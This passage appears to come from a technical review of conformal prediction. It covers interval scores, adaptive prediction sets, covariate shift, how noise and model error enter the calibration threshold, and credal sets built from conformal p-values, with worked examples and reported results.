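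s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / σ(x).

The interval is f(x) ± qσ(x), where f(x) is the prediction, σ(x) measures its difficulty, and q is a threshold. In *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (2014), Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman extended their 2008 work, which predicted each answer by averaging the answers of the k most similar training examples. They based σ(x) either on the distance from x to those examples or on the standard deviation of those examples' answers. The distance is larger where there is less data near x, so it relates to missing knowledge, while the standard deviation mostly reflects noise.

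On Boston house prices at 90% coverage, the split method's median interval was $13,700 wide with the plain score, $11,600 with distances, $11,100 with standard deviations and $10,700 with both. At 99% coverage, distances helped much more than standard deviations: the median width was $38,800 with the plain score, $36,700 with standard deviations and $30,400 with distances. But there were only 99 calibration houses, so the 99% threshold was the largest score. Later work mostly scaled scores by noise, and *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) describes σ as often an estimate of the noise's standard deviation.

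When σ comes from a second regression, it learns from the model's errors on its own training data. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, point out that these errors are too small, and close to zero for a neural network that has nearly memorised its training data. The estimated σ then says little about which inputs are difficult. They propose a model that directly estimates a low and a high quantile of the answer at each input, usually the 5% and 95% quantiles for a 90% interval. Training for the 95% quantile penalises an estimate that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best estimate is the value that 95% of answers stay below. The score is

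s(x, y) = max{q_low(x) − y, y − q_high(x)},

which is positive if y lies outside the two quantiles and negative if it lies between them. The interval runs from q_low(x) − q to q_high(x) + q. If the estimated quantiles for a house are $200,000 and $260,000 and the threshold q is $10,000, the interval is $190,000 to $270,000. If the quantiles were too cautious on the calibration data, q is negative and the interval shrinks.

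On eleven datasets, with answers rescaled to an average size of 1, neural networks gave 90% intervals with an average length of 2.16 using the plain score, 1.81 using the divided score and 1.40 using quantiles. Without calibration, the quantile networks' intervals averaged 1.49 and covered only 88.5% of the answers. Calibration adds the same q at every input, so all the variation in width comes from the estimated quantiles. If those are wrong in a region with little data, calibration can't correct them there.

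For labels, the scores use the model's estimated probabilities. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) showed in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* that, if the true label probabilities p(y|x) are known, the sets with the fewest labels on average for a given marginal coverage contain every label with p(y|x) ≥ t, with the same threshold t for all inputs. Each label adds one to the size of a set and adds coverage in proportion to its probability, so taking the most probable labels first, across all inputs, reaches 90% coverage with the smallest average set size. With estimated probabilities, this rule uses the score from the cat, dog and fox example, which is one minus the label's probability.

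Prediction sets with the smallest average size can have poor coverage on hard inputs. Suppose that 80% of inputs are easy, with one label of probability 0.98, and the other 20% are hard, with four labels of probability 0.32, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.20. Including every label with probability at least t = 0.26 gives 90% coverage overall. Easy inputs then get one label and hard inputs get two, but the sets for hard inputs contain the true label only 58% of the time.

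Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, use adaptive prediction sets instead, which go down the list of labels at each input until their probabilities add up to enough. If the labels are in order of estimated probability, the score of label y is

s(x, y) = (sum of the probabilities down to and including y) − u · (probability of y),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The random part matters when the last label would take the total past the target. At the hard inputs three labels reach only 0.80 and four reach 1.00, so the method includes the fourth label half of the time.

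| Rule, with the true probabilities | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probability threshold | 1 label, 98% coverage | 2 labels, 58% coverage | 1.20 |
| Adaptive prediction sets | 0.92 labels on average, 90% coverage | 3.5 labels on average, 90% coverage | 1.43 |

With the true probabilities, the adaptive score is uniform between 0 and 1 at every input, so one threshold on that score gives the same coverage everywhere. Romano and colleagues tested this on simulated data with ten labels. Given the true probabilities, their sets had the right coverage even in the worst-covered slices of the data, while the single-threshold rule's sets fell well short. When a support vector machine estimated the probabilities, their coverage in the worst slices was still almost exactly right, and with a random forest it was slightly low.

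In this example the true probabilities are known, so the 3.5 labels at hard inputs reflect only noise. When the probabilities are estimates, the size of the set at each input depends on the model's output there, even if that output is wrong. If a network assigns a probability of 0.99 to the wrong label for an unfamiliar animal, both rules usually return only that label. Model error does affect the threshold, which is the same for all inputs, and later work separated the effect of model error on the threshold from the effect of noise. Other scores, from 2024 on, take σ or its equivalent from ensembles or Bayesian models.

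### When new inputs differ from the calibration data

If the new inputs come from a different source than the calibration data, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds. In the example above, if the share of hard inputs rises to 80%, the single threshold still gives each hard input two labels, and overall coverage drops from 90% to 66%. The adaptive sets stay at 90% because they cover 90% of each kind of input, but this depends on the probabilities being accurate.

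Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the distribution of labels at each input unchanged. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues, 2019) showed how to restore coverage in this case. Let w(x) be how common inputs like x are in the new data divided by how common they were in the calibration data. Each calibration score gets the weight w of its input, and an imaginary score of infinity gets the new input's weight. The threshold is the smallest score at which the weights, added up from the lowest score, reach a share 1 − α of the total. With equal weights, this is the ordinary threshold. In the example, easy inputs get a weight of 1/4 and hard ones a weight of 4. The rule then keeps labels with a probability of at least 0.20, so hard inputs get all four labels.

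The user has to know w or estimate it from unlabelled new inputs. Gibbs and colleagues note that two papers from 2022 estimate it this way. The method also requires that only the mix of inputs has changed. If a new camera makes foxes look like dogs, the labels at each input have changed too, and reweighting the inputs can't correct for that. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to shifts in both inputs and labels, but again only for a class of shifts that the user specifies.

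Reweighting works sensibly when the calibration data hold almost nothing relevant to the new input. If that input's weight is more than a fraction α of the total, including its own, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. With 1,000 calibration points of average weight 1 and α = 0.1, this happens when the input is more than about 111 times as common in the new data as in the old. The large set then does mean that data are missing, but that information comes from w. An unweighted method would return a set of ordinary size at the same input.

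*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, 2023) showed that weights can also help a user who doesn't know how the data have changed. The user fixes the weights in advance, for instance giving recent examples more weight than old ones. Coverage is then at least 1 − α minus a weighted sum of terms, one per calibration example. Each term measures how much the distribution of the data would change if that example swapped places with the new one. The user can run the method without knowing these terms, but then doesn't know how much coverage has been lost.

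For data that change in large and unknown ways, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points to an online method that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. After each prediction, the user learns the true answer, then makes the next set larger if the last one missed it and slightly smaller if the last one contained it. Average coverage over the whole stream then matches the target, however the data change, but the method doesn't guarantee coverage over any particular stretch.

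## 2019–2025: how noise and model error enter the conformal threshold

In their 2019 survey of ways to handle uncertainty, Hüllermeier and Waegeman wrote that the role of noise and missing knowledge in conformal prediction was "not immediately clear". Most methods make a prediction and then report how uncertain it is. In conformal prediction, the user first fixes the uncertainty, for example at a 10% error rate, and the method adjusts the prediction to match. Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore called it "orthogonal" to the other methods. The stated error rate is the same for every input, so only the prediction set can differ between a familiar photograph and a strange one.

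### The view that conformal prediction captures noise

Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025) write in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* that standard scores "primarily capture" aleatoric uncertainty. Their example is a regression with almost no training data for inputs between 7 and 8. The curve's behavior there is unknown, so the intervals should be wide, but standard split conformal prediction gives narrow ones. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on networks that can express ignorance, states that the method "fundamentally captures aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty".

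One argument for this view is that split conformal prediction trains a single model and then holds it fixed. Bianchi, in *Conformal Prediction*, contrasts this with Bayesian forecasting, which averages over all plausible values of the model's parameters θ. The variance of a Bayesian forecast is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ]),

where the outer average and the outer variance run over the plausible values of θ. The first term is noise. The second is the disagreement among plausible models about the average answer, and it is large where the training data leave the model undetermined. Split conformal prediction has no counterpart to the second term, because it uses only one value of θ.

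A first-order predictor gives the fair coin and the untossed coin the same label distribution, so both coins get the same scores and the same prediction set, whatever the threshold. Javanmardi and colleagues point out that a predicted label distribution can represent noise but not how far it is from the true distribution.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, demonstrate this with simulated clusters of points, one cluster per label. They place a test point midway between the clusters, where there are few data, and then move the clusters together until they overlap. Missing knowledge at the test point falls because more data lie nearby, and noise rises because the labels now mix. The model's output there stays uniform, so its entropy doesn't change.

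*Epistemic Deep Learning* adds a weaker argument, that the method works by testing hypotheses on the distribution of the scores. But a score measures how far a prediction was from the truth, and a prediction can miss because the outcome is random or because the model is wrong. Gammerman and Vovk's test with a wrong prior showed that model error does affect the intervals.

### One threshold from a mixture

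Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, trace where it gets in. They assume that the answer is Y = f(X) + ε, where f is the true relation and ε is noise, whose spread may depend on the input. The trained model is f̂, and its error at an input x is δ(x) = f(x) − f̂(x). The usual score for numerical answers is then

R = |Y − f̂(X)| = |ε + δ(X)|.

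At a fixed input x, the score has a local distribution, F(t | x) = P(|ε + δ(x)| ≤ t). If the model is perfect at x, this distribution depends only on the noise ε. If there is no noise, the score always equals |δ(x)|.

Calibration pools the scores from all inputs. Their overall distribution is a mixture of the local ones, each weighted by how common its input is:

F(t) = ∫ F(t | x) dP(x).

With plenty of calibration data, the threshold q is the smallest t for which F(t) reaches 1 − α. Noise and model error affect q only through the integral F(t), and Sale and colleagues conclude that "there is no way to disentangle them". The average squared score also combines the two. If the noise averages zero at every input and has variance σ²(x), then E[R²] = E[σ²(X)] + E[δ²(X)], and the calibration scores provide only the total.

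*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024), another thesis, works through a case where the answer is the sum of two features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, plus standard normal noise. The model predicts the first feature and leaves out the second, so its error, apart from the noise, equals the second feature. The 90% threshold is 1.90, compared with 1.645 for a perfect model. But a perfect model would produce the same distribution of scores if the noise were the sum of a standard normal number and one drawn evenly between −1 and 1. According to the thesis, there is "no hope of decomposing" the uncertainty without further information. If nobody could measure the second feature, its variation would count as noise and only its average, 0.5, as model error, but the scores would not change.

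### Two worlds with the same intervals

Noise and model error can produce the same conformal threshold. Suppose that in one case the model is perfect and the noise is standard normal at every input. In another, there is no noise, but the model's errors across the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The score is the absolute value of a standard normal number in both cases, so the calibration data look alike and the 90% threshold is 1.645. The user gets the interval f̂(x) ± 1.645 at every input in either case.

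In the noisy world, every interval has a 90% chance of containing the answer, and more training data would not make it narrower. In the noiseless world, the interval always contains the answer for 90% of inputs and never for the other 10%. A better model there would shrink the intervals towards a single point. A world with both noise and model error can also give the same threshold, for example when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the model errors have one of 0.8.

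The user could tell the two worlds apart by measuring the answer twice at the same input. In the noisy world the two measurements would differ by about 1.1 on average, and in the other world they would be identical. Ordinary calibration data contain only one answer per input, so conformal prediction cannot make this comparison. The width of 3.29 correctly reflects how often the model misses, but it doesn't show whether noise or model error causes the misses.

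### Constant noise, and an error that varies

Sale and colleagues begin with the case where noise and model error are the same at every input. The local score distributions are all identical to the mixture, so the threshold is right for each input separately and the intervals have conditional coverage. Suppose the noise is standard normal and the model is always too low by 1. The 90% threshold is 2.28, and each interval contains the answer 90% of the time. The interval accounts for both kinds of uncertainty, but noise with a standard deviation of 1.39 and a perfect model would give the same interval. The user can also easily remove this error by adding 1 to every prediction, because the signed differences between the answers and the predictions average 1.

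Real models are usually wrong at some inputs and right at others. Suppose that the noise is standard normal everywhere and that the model is off by 10 on 5% of inputs and perfect on the rest. Intervals of moderate width miss nearly every answer in the 5%, so the method has to cover 0.90/0.95 = 94.7% of the remaining answers to reach the guaranteed 90% overall. This takes a threshold of 1.94.

The size of the error hardly matters in this example. If the model were off by 1,000 on the same 5% of inputs, the threshold would still be 1.94. What matters is how the share of bad inputs compares with the error rate the user tolerates, here 10%:

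| Share of inputs where the model is off by 10 | Threshold | Coverage at the other inputs | Coverage at these inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.645 | 90% | none affected |
| 5% | 1.94 | 94.7% | 0% |
| 9% | 2.54 | 98.9% | 0% |
| 12% | 9.03 | 100% | 17% |
| 20% | 10.00 | 100% | 50% |

As long as bad inputs make up less than 10% of the total, the method can miss them and still meet its coverage target, and the other inputs get slightly wider intervals than they need. Above 10%, it has to cover some of the bad inputs, so the threshold jumps and every interval becomes about five times as wide as a perfect model would require. Lowering the permitted error rate has a similar effect. With 5% bad inputs and a 99% coverage target, the threshold is 10.84 at every input.

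Model error does enter the conformal threshold, so it is too strong to say that conformal prediction captures only noise. But the error widens the intervals for all inputs, including those where the model is right, and doesn't widen them further where the model is wrong. With a plain score, the widths don't show where the noise is either.

The calibration data in this example do contain evidence of the problem, since about 50 of 1,000 calibration points would have scores near 10. But the threshold depends only on the sorted scores, so it doesn't reflect which inputs they came from. If the user can describe the bad inputs as a group, she can calibrate that group separately, and the thresholds become 11.28 inside it and 1.645 outside. Even then, she can't tell from the 11.28 threshold whether the model is bad on that group or the answers are very noisy.

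The same happens with labels. Suppose a network always gives its three labels probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, when the true ones are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The true label is the network's second choice in a quarter of the calibration photographs, so the threshold for 90% coverage admits second choices. Every set then contains two labels, and the sets contain the true label 95% of the time. Calibration has corrected the overconfidence because it was the same on every photograph. Now suppose the network is overconfident in this way on only 5% of photographs, and its first choice is right 98% of the time on the others. First choices are then right 96.6% of the time overall, so every set contains only the first choice. On the overconfident 5%, the sets contain the true label only 70% of the time.

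### Dividing by the noise

When noise varies between inputs, a single threshold on the plain score makes intervals too wide where the noise is low and too narrow where it is high. For example, if the model is perfect and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at half of the inputs and 3 at the other half, the 90% threshold is 3.85, which covers nearly 100% of the answers at the low-noise inputs and 80% at the high-noise ones. The usual remedy is to divide the score by an estimate σ̂(x) of the local noise standard deviation. If that estimate is correct, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, and the intervals are ±1.645 at the low-noise inputs and ±4.93 at the high-noise ones, with 90% coverage at both.

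Sale and colleagues extend this result to a model with a constant error δ₀. Their derivation treats |ε + δ₀| ≤ t as equivalent to |ε| ≤ t − |δ₀|, which is true only if δ₀ is zero. Suppose the model in the example is too low by 1 everywhere. The threshold for the divided score is then 2.05, and coverage is 85% at the quiet inputs and 95% at the noisy ones. An error of 1 matters more where the noise level is 1 than where it is 3, but dividing by the noise level gives the noisy inputs three times as much extra width. Dividing by the true noise level therefore adapts the intervals to noise but not to the model's error, even when that error is constant.

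In practice nobody knows the true noise level, and the estimate σ̂(x) can contain model error. At a given input, the average squared difference between answer and prediction is σ²(x) + δ²(x). A second model trained on fresh data to predict these squared differences will learn this sum, so in the earlier example it could predict large errors on the bad 5% of inputs. But at an input unlike any in the data, σ̂(x) is an extrapolation, and nothing makes it large. The gap between 7 and 8 in the example of Cabezas and colleagues seems unlikely to widen an interval this way.

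Sale and colleagues conclude that if noise and model error both vary freely, the score itself has to respond to both at each input. They point to scores that use the spread of an ensemble or a Bayesian model, including the one Cabezas and colleagues propose.

### Do unfamiliar inputs get larger sets?

An obvious objection is that even if the threshold is global, the model's output depends on the input. Given an unfamiliar input, a model may well spread its probability over many answers, and the prediction set would then be large exactly where knowledge is missing.

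For numerical answers, the plain score cannot give a wider interval at an unfamiliar input, and with quantile scores the width there depends on how the quantile model extrapolates. Among the established scores, only those that Papadopoulos and colleagues scaled by the distance to the nearest training examples reliably widen the interval at such inputs.

Looking at the p-values instead of the widths doesn't help distinguish familiar inputs from strange ones. In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) prove that for the plain score, the divided score and, under a condition on its range, the quantile score, the candidate answers have the same list of p-values at every input. With 99 calibration points and no ties, the list is 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 for both a familiar house and a strange one, so no measure computed from the p-values alone can tell them apart.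 The houses differ only in which answers have those p-values, and the score determines this.

The objection has some force when a classifier gives no label a high probability. Cabezas and colleagues argue that where training data are scarce, the estimated probabilities tend to be low for all labels, which makes the sets larger. But networks don't always behave like this. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two test photographs that an image classifier got wrong, one labeled "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and the other "stone wall" with 88%. A method that adds labels until their combined probability reaches 80% would return a single wrong label for each.

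Chau and colleagues tested how well set size detects unfamiliar images. They took a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, calibrated it on 5,000 ordinary test photographs, and mixed more ordinary photographs with images from other sources. They measured the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a larger set than an ordinary one, counting ties as half, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Unfamiliar images | Set size, 10% error rate | Set size, 5% error rate | Set size, 1% error rate | Entropy of the network's output |
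|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (other kinds of objects) | 50.0% | 53.9% | 82.8% | 85.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 50.0% | 55.1% | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs of the same ten classes) | 50.0% | 50.5% | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage | 50.0% | 51.6% | 65.3% | 68.6% |

At the most common setting, a 10% error rate, set size was useless because every image got a set of the same size. The network is probably too accurate on ordinary photographs for set sizes to vary. If it gives the true label a probability above one half on at least nine in ten calibration photographs, the rule keeps only labels with a probability above one half, and no photograph can have two of those. Chau and colleagues also put the top label into any set that would otherwise be empty, so every set would contain exactly one label.

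Without that last step, unfamiliarity would often have made the sets smaller. Suppose the rule keeps labels with a probability of at least 0.7. If the network gives a familiar cat a probability above 0.7 of being a cat, the set is {cat}. If it gives an unfamiliar animal probabilities of 0.40 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.25 for fox, the set is empty. Someone who treats only large sets as a warning would miss this animal, whereas the credibility score from the 1990s would have flagged it.

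At a 1% error rate, the threshold is loose enough that the sets include extra labels when the network spreads its probability over several of them. Set size then detects clothing well and other objects fairly well, but it was still less accurate than the entropy of the network's probabilities in three of the four comparisons. Both measures depend on how spread out those probabilities are, and counting labels usually loses part of that information. Neither measure flags an input on which the network is confidently wrong. A blurred photograph of a cat can also spread out the probabilities, so a large set doesn't show which kind of uncertainty caused it. For this reason, Chau and colleagues interpret their conformal measures as total uncertainty.

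In classification, the claim that set size measures noise is not fully settled. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) reports that the entropy of the label given the input affects expected set size, but that nobody has formalised the connection between set size and aleatoric uncertainty.

### When the method refits the model

The argument that conformal prediction holds its model fixed applies only to the split version. Full conformal prediction refits the model for every candidate label, and Zargarbashi and colleagues show that this refitting responds to missing knowledge.

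Suppose a network gives a photographed animal a 0.20 probability of being a fox, and the rule keeps labels above 0.30. Full conformal prediction adds the photograph to the training data, labeled as a fox, and refits the network. If the data already contain many similar animals, the probability changes little, perhaps to 0.21, and fox stays out of the prediction set. If they contain none, the one added example may raise the probability to 0.45, and fox enters the set. The same could happen with dog and cat, so the set for an unfamiliar input can include labels that would be left out for a familiar one.

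Zargarbashi and colleagues call the increase "formability" and relate it exactly to epistemic uncertainty for a Bayesian model. Let p be the probability of a label at the new input, which varies between the plausible models, and let w be its average over them. After the label is added to the data, Bayes' rule weights each model in proportion to its p, so the average becomes E[p²]/w. The increase is therefore

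E[p²]/w − w = Var(p)/w,

and multiplying it by w gives the variance of p among the plausible models, which is a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. One head raises the untossed coin's probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, an increase of 1/6. Half of that is 1/12, the variance of a bias that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For a coin with 500 heads in a thousand tosses, the increase is only 0.0005.

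The size of a full conformal set still does not measure missing knowledge. Refitting lets the model learn from the calibration data, which usually improves it and makes the sets smaller, but it pulls the model towards each candidate label, which makes them larger. Adding the new example can also shift the threshold. On CIFAR-10 and on a graph of scientific papers, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that the gap between full and split sets narrowed and then reversed with more calibration data or fewer input features. In their simulations, the full set included wrong labels where calibration points were sparse but not where they were dense.

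Noise also enlarges the full set, so a user would have to compare it with the split set at the same input and still separate the effect of the better model. Zargarbashi and colleagues get further by estimating the variance directly instead of using the sets. In many of their tests, this estimate performs about as well as the best existing measures of epistemic uncertainty. Their formula is exact for Bayesian training, but they have to approximate it for ordinary networks.

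## 2022–2026: reading a set of probability distributions out of conformal p-values

The p-values of cat, dog and fox can serve as upper limits on probabilities, though they are not probabilities themselves. These limits define a credal set, the output of a second-order predictor. Split conformal prediction would then turn an ordinary classifier into a second-order predictor without changing the model, and the width of the credal set might show missing knowledge that the size of the prediction set does not. A group of researchers proposed this in February 2026, but eight months later they withdrew the interpretation while keeping the mathematics.

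### Upper limits from p-values

*Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes the construction and credits it to Cella and Martin (2022). The upper probability of an event (any set of labels) is the largest p-value among its labels. One of the labels is certain to be true, so the event "cat, dog or fox" must have an upper probability of 1. But the p-values in the example are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so the rule gives this event only 0.5.

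Cella and Martin suggested two repairs. The user can divide all p-values by the largest, which gives 1, 0.6 and 0.2, or raise only the largest to 1, which gives 1, 0.3 and 0.1. Raising only the largest leaves tighter limits, and later work mostly does that. The lower probability of an event is one minus the upper probability of its opposite, so the limits for the photograph are:

| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
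|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.7 | 1 |
| dog | 0 | 0.3 |
| fox | 0 | 0.1 |
| cat or dog | 0.9 | 1 |
| cat or fox | 0.7 | 1 |
| dog or fox | 0 | 0.3 |

The credal set contains every label distribution that respects these limits. It is enough to require that dog and fox together have a probability of at most 0.3 and fox alone at most 0.1. The set includes certainty of cat, (1, 0, 0), and also (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). It excludes the network's own output, (0.65, 0.30, 0.05), which gives dog and fox 0.35 together, so the set is not a margin of error around the network's estimate.

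In an equivalent description by Chau and colleagues, 0.7 of the probability must go to cat, another 0.2 can be split in any way between cat and dog, and the last 0.1 can be split in any way among all three labels. These amounts are the gaps between the p-values 1, 0.3 and 0.1, and between 0.1 and 0.

### The prediction set as a summary of the credal set

Caprio and colleagues proved that the conformal prediction set at error rate α is the smallest set of labels to which every distribution in the credal set gives a probability of at least 1 − α. Statisticians who work with credal sets call this an imprecise highest density region. At α = 0.2, every member of the credal set gives {cat, dog} at least 0.9, but some members give {cat} only 0.7, so the prediction set is {cat, dog}. At α = 0.05, the required probability is 0.95, and only the full set of labels reaches it under every member. The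 rule that keeps labels with a p-value above α produces the same two sets.

The credal set thus encodes the prediction sets for all error rates, so it depends on the choice of score but not on the user's choice of α. A score that assigns every example the same value gives a credal set of all distributions, however good the model is. Caprio and colleagues note that a different score may give a smaller credal set, but that shrinking it beyond some point may take more data.

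Raising the largest p-value adds the top label to prediction sets that would otherwise be empty. At α = 0.6, for example, the original set for the photograph is empty, while the credal set gives {cat}. Chau and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of change. Adding a label can't reduce coverage.

But the change discards credibility, the size of the largest p-value. Suppose the digit classifier receives a letter, and one digit has a p-value of 0.02 while the other nine each have 0.01. The repair raises the 0.02 to 1 and leaves the others at 0.01, so every distribution in the credal set gives the top digit a probability of at least 99%. Dividing by the largest p-value would instead have given the top digit 1 and the other nine 0.5 each, which produces a very wide credal set. Chau and colleagues acknowledge that the repair removes a way of signalling extreme uncertainty at atypical inputs.

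### Whether the true distribution is in the set

Cella and Martin proved that the chance of the true label falling in an event with an upper probability of α or less is at most α. So over many photographs, the p-values limit the true label's probability to 0.3 or less at most 30% of the time.

Like coverage, this guarantee averages over inputs and calibration data, so the credal set for a given photograph may not contain the photograph's true label distribution. If it always did, every prediction set would have conditional coverage, which no useful method can guarantee in general.

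Caprio and colleagues, who treat the simpler case of data without inputs, conclude that the credal set contains the distribution that generated the data. This can't hold for every dataset. Suppose a coin lands tails with probability 0.4, the data are 100 tosses, and the score of a side is one minus its frequency. If a minority of the tosses, t, are tails, the upper probability of tails is (t + 1)/101. With 39 or fewer tails, which happens in 46% of datasets, this limit is below 0.4, so the credal set excludes the true distribution.

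The credal set is skewed towards certainty. In an example from Caprio and colleagues, the data are 20 A's, 30 B's and 50 C's. The p-values are 21/101 for A, 51/101 for B and 1 for C, so A has a probability of at most 0.21, and A and B together have at most 0.50. The observed frequencies (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) lie almost on the edge of this set, while the distribution that gives C a probability of 1 lies inside it. Caprio and colleagues describe the set as pushed towards the boundary.

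This undermines a common way of splitting the uncertainty in a credal set, which takes the lowest entropy of any member as the noise. The distribution that gives the top label probability 1 is always a member and has zero entropy, so the measured noise in a conformal credal set is always zero, even when half of the observations are A's and B's. Caprio and colleagues consider this a shortcoming of the repair, though they add that the choice of noise measure contributes to it.

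Caprio and colleagues also ask why the credal set is so small, given that conformal prediction makes no assumption about the coin before the data come in. A Bayesian who wants to assume nothing can start with every possible belief about the coin's bias. But some of those beliefs are so extreme that no finite number of tosses changes them, so her credal set for the next toss still runs from 0 to 1 after a thousand tosses. They conjecture that conformal prediction avoids this because it satisfies only half-coherence, a weaker version of the consistency normally required in the theory of credal sets.

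### February 2026: disagreement as epistemic uncertainty

In the first version of their paper, Chau and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty by how much the distributions in the credal set differ. Their measure was the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event. For the photograph it is 0.3, the gap for "cat" and for its opposite, "dog or fox".

The largest gap between an event's upper and lower probabilities always equals the second-largest p-value. For any event, the gap is its upper probability plus that of its opposite, minus 1. Whichever of the two contains the top label has an upper probability of 1, so the gap equals the other's upper probability, which is at most the second-largest p-value. The gap reaches that value when the event is the top label alone.

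Chau and colleagues gave a new interpretation to a number that was already known, since one minus the second-largest p-value is the confidence that Saunders and colleagues had reported in 1999. They defined epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that arises when someone reasons about an outcome using several plausible distributions. A credal set is by definition a collection of plausible distributions, so under this definition its width must represent epistemic uncertainty.

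They tested the idea with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label next. Labels should help most where knowledge is missing, so a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should choose useful examples. A random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) received 300 labels, one at a time, each for the example with the highest uncertainty. On one collection of handwritten digits, it reached 97.7% accuracy using the second-largest p-value to measure uncertainty, and 94.9% to 97.0% using set size at five error rates. On another, it reached 95.3% with the second-largest p-value and 95.4% with set size at its best error rate. This version of the paper compared its measures only with set size, so it doesn't show whether the network's or forest's own probabilities would have done as well.

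### October 2026: total conformal uncertainty

The revision has a new title and calls the same quantities "total conformal uncertainty". Epistemic uncertainty should vanish when there is nothing left to learn, but if the labels are noisy, the conformal credal set doesn't shrink to a point even with a perfect model and unlimited calibration data.

The fair coin is the clearest case. A perfect model gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, so every calibration score and both candidates' scores are 0.5, and both p-values are 1. The credal set then contains every distribution, from certain heads to certain tails, and the disagreement is 1, the largest possible value. This credal set would be appropriate for a coin whose bias is completely unknown, but this coin's bias is known exactly.

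Noise of other strengths gives intermediate results. Suppose that every photograph has a 70% chance of one label and a 30% chance of another, and that the network outputs exactly these probabilities. With unlimited calibration data, 70% of the scores are 0.3 and 30% are 0.7, so the p-values are 1 and 0.3. The disagreement of 0.3 is the probability of the less likely label, which is pure noise. Now suppose instead that every photograph has one definite label, and that the network still outputs 0.7 and 0.3 for every photograph but ranks the true label second in 30% of cases. The scores, p-values and credal set are the same, but the disagreement of 0.3 is now pure model error.

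Chau and colleagues prove that the credal set contains a single distribution only if the second-largest p-value is zero, and that this distribution then gives one label probability 1. The set can therefore never shrink to a distribution such as (0.7, 0.3) alone. With n calibration examples, every p-value is at least 1/(n + 1), so in practice the set never shrinks to a single distribution at all.

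They also checked the claim in a simulation with three labels, using a logistic regression that had the right form to learn the true probabilities. With 30,000 training and 30,000 calibration examples, the second-largest p-value averaged 0.1625. With the true probabilities and 200,000 calibration examples, it averaged 0.1629, so the disagreement remained even though there was almost nothing left to learn. This limiting average fell when they made the labels less random, and it reached zero for labels with no randomness.

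### What the credal measures add to set size

The revision compares five summaries of the credal set against set size. They include the second-largest p-value and generalised Hartley nonspecificity, which multiplies each freely movable amount of probability by the base-2 logarithm of the number of labels it can go to, then adds the products. For the photograph, this gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.58 = 0.36 bits.

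Both measures summarize the size of the prediction set across all error rates α. The photograph's set has three labels for α below 0.1, two for α between 0.1 and 0.3, and one above that, once the repair has filled the empty sets. The second-largest p-value, 0.3, is the share of all error rates at which the set has more than one label. The Hartley measure is the logarithm of the set's size, averaged over all error rates. The set size at α = 0.1 alone leaves out the sizes at other error rates.

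Chau and colleagues tested the measures on selective prediction, in which a network declines to answer the test inputs with the highest uncertainty. The result is its accuracy on the rest, averaged across all refusal rates. They used seven combinations of dataset and trained network, ten random splits of each, and four scores. They also used the measures to tell damaged CIFAR-10 photographs from ordinary ones, where a result of 50 is again no better than guessing. The table gives results for the simplest score, one minus the label's probability. ImageNetV2 has a thousand classes.

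| Measure | Selective prediction, ImageNetV2 | Detecting damaged CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Hartley | 88.07 | 68.93 |
| Set size, best of three error rates | 87.06 | 65.3 |
| Second-largest p-value | 86.17 | 68.58 |
| Entropy of the network's output | 85.1 | 68.63 |

The Hartley measure beats the best set size by a point on ImageNetV2 and beats entropy by 0.3 points on the damaged photographs. The second-largest p-value, the measure from February, does worse than the best set size in one test and slightly worse than entropy in the other.

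The second result occurs because, with this score, a label's p-value rises with the probability the network gives it. Sorting inputs by their second-largest p-value therefore gives the same order, apart from ties, as sorting them by the network's second-highest probability. On ImageNetV2, the two measures have the same average result to two decimals.

One minus the network's highest probability is an even simpler measure, and it is hard to beat. With the simplest score, the Hartley measure beats it by more than a point on two of the seven combinations, including the one in the table, and is within 0.3 points of it on the other five. With adaptive prediction sets, the Hartley measure falls 3.2 points behind on ImageNetV2. It falls 2.0 points behind with a variant that penalises labels ranked below fifth, and 0.2 behind with one that uses only the highest probability and the ranks of the other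 labels. With each of these three scores, the Hartley measure does worse than the highest probability on all seven combinations.

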